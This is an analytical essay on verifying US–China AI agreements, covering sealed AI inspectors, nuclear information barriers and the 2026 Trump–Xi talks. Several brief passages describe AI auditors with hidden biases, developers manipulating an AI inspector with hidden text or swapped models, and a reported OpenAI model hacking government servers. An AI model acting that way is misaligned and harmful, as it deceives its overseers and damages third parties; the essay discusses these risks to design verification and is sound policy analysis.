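An AI inspector might examine secrets that neither government would show the other. The two countries would agree on a model to act as the inspector and install it in a sealed facility. The Chinese developer would supply the model to be tested, and the Americans would supply their test questions. The inspector would run the test and report only "pass" or "fail", and technicians would then wipe the inspector's memory.

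Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) set out the general idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*. Cryptographic methods already let two parties compute a joint result from secret data without revealing the data to each other. These methods have mathematical guarantees, but they are too slow for very large calculations and only work on questions written as exact calculations. A capable AI model can answer vaguer questions, such as whether two research projects overlap. Shumailov and colleagues would limit the model's inputs and outputs, control where information can flow, and ensure that the model keeps nothing afterwards. This approach is more flexible, but the parties must trust the model instead of a mathematical proof.

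Even a short verdict leaks a little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so an inspecting country that could choose its questions freely might learn a valuable secret in an afternoon. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

#### What nuclear inspectors tried

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because radiation from a warhead can show that it is genuine but also reveals details of its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers, which hide the measurements and display only the result. A detector passed its readings to a simple computer, which compared them with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and lit a green or red lamp. In 2000 American scientists demonstrated an information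 barrier to Russian officials on a plutonium component from a nuclear weapon. The two countries never adopted the barriers for routine inspections.

The host had to be sure that the measuring equipment would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged it to give a passing result. Either side could have tampered with it while the other was away. A partial remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one measures the warhead and which ones they take apart.

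In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that avoids the hidden computer. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so the total comes to 1,000, and prepares every other detector to reach the same total. A second warhead of the same design also brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspectors learn only that the two match. A fake leaves some totals too high or too low. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which set measures the known warhead and which measures the one in question. A host that rigs one set has a 50% chance of being caught each round, and a 97% chance over five rounds.

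This works because the inspectors only have to check whether two objects are the same. They can do this for AI models by comparing hashes. But there is no reference copy of a safe model, so comparison can't show that a new model is safe.

#### Three things both sides would have to trust

An AI inspector is also far harder to check than a lamp and a simple computer. Both countries would have to trust its parameters, hardware and inputs, and nobody has yet solved this problem.

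The United States and China would each suspect the other's AI auditors of a hidden tendency to approve products from their home country. The tests in AuditBench suggest that neither could be confident of finding such a tendency. If each country supplied its own auditor and both auditors had to approve every product, either government could block the other's products by making its auditor too strict. The two countries could instead train one auditor together on data that both had examined. But an auditor able to judge frontier models would itself have to be very capable, so they would have to develop advanced AI jointly before they could check each other.

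The inspector would run on chips probably made by one country or its allies, which raises the same doubts about suppliers as the devices for checking a halt. It can also judge only what it receives. A developer could submit a harmless model and use another, or hide text in its records that manipulates the inspector. Dealing with a swapped model would require guards, hashes and chip counts.

AI inspectors therefore look most useful for narrow questions whose answers both sides can test, such as whether a training log contains a forbidden type of data. Each side could plant examples and see whether the inspector found them. A general verdict on safety is subject to the same limits as any AI audit, and is harder to reach because the party under inspection may be a state.

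### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI differ.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The official summary does not mention AI | Announced a dialogue between the governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for AI incidents | Also announced the incident channel |
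| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |

Officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks began. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under Biden's successor. The Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by general diplomats and security officials, who had neither the technical expertise nor the authority to deal with frontier models.

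China presented a new dialogue as a formal result of the Beijing meeting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran, but does not mention AI.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House added that the leaders would call the technology "super intelligence." It also said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times notes that Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

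#### The incident channel

The case for the channel became clearer during Xi's visit, when news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Alpert argues in *US v China* that AI systems could now commit hostile acts without a political decision. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt warning through the channel might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by Washington.

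A government has a selfish reason to send such a warning, since it wants to avoid retaliation. But a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same message. The recipient would have more reason to believe the warning if the sender shut the system down and handed over its records. A government also can't report what its companies haven't noticed or haven't told it.

The two governments have published few details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials still had to settle the details.

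#### "Minimum guardrails"

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". It also reports his warning that the technology had "some bad elements". The same day he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we didn't get into the definition".

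Trump repeated the claim in Washington the next day, promising "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would require or when the two governments would negotiate them. Any guardrail would have to control something, and he had just opposed "anything to control" the technology. He may see no contradiction, since he can reject rules from an international body and still make a bargain with Xi.

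The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. It uses the ordinary term "artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention guardrails. The evidence for an agreed guardrail therefore comes mainly from Trump, but the omission isn't evidence that Xi refused one, since a short official summary can leave things out, as the American one did in May.

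#### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions from one television interview. In the first, people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

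The first version would cover each target that a drone selects. The second might allow an officer to start an operation and then let AI choose every target. Both go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither defines "involved". More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. If no one can check compliance, each army will probably keep people in charge only to the extent that it already wants to.

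#### Who would carry out an agreement

The Asia Society thinks the dialogue faces a practical obstacle as well as distrust, because the officials who can test frontier models and those who can stop a release mostly work in different places. CAISI has the most testing experience in the American government but no power over releases. China's internet regulator can block a service, but China has no agency that specialises in the risks of frontier models. China presents a network of institutions as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but the network does no testing itself, although some of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make cooperation awkward.

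The Asia Society therefore expects at least one to two years of small steps, beginning with risks that both governments already recognise. It suggests that nuclear, biological and similar weapons may be the easiest early subject, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to obtain them. Cyberattacks are more sensitive, partly because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. A joint test of whether AI systems help with biological weapons would also depend less on trust, because each country has reason to adopt a fairly similar guardrail on its own.

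### China's proposals and Russia's part

Beijing wants AI rules to come from international bodies in which it has influence. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025. Xi has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The Asia Society expects China to try to route AI governance through these bodies and the United Nations. Trump rejected a similar approach in Shenzhen. A bilateral agreement suits Washington better, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump called the United States and China the only leading players in the field.

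He is roughly right about rules on training frontier models. But an agreement between the two on how models are used would leave out Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose hackers can use models that other countries built.

Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to a joint statement with Trump and Xi. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI. Russia and China had named AI as a field of cooperation in a joint declaration in May, according to Gulf Today (2026), but that plan did not limit the technology.

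The nuclear dialogue would be a natural place to extend the Lima statement to Russia. China may resist going much further, since the Global Times article calls three-way nuclear negotiations unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. China could accept a statement on human control without dropping that objection, because the statement would not require it to count or reduce its weapons.

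Such a statement would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership, and outsiders still do not know exactly how much of it depends on people. But without at least a Russian promise, the pledge on human control leaves out more than two-fifths of the world's nuclear warheads.
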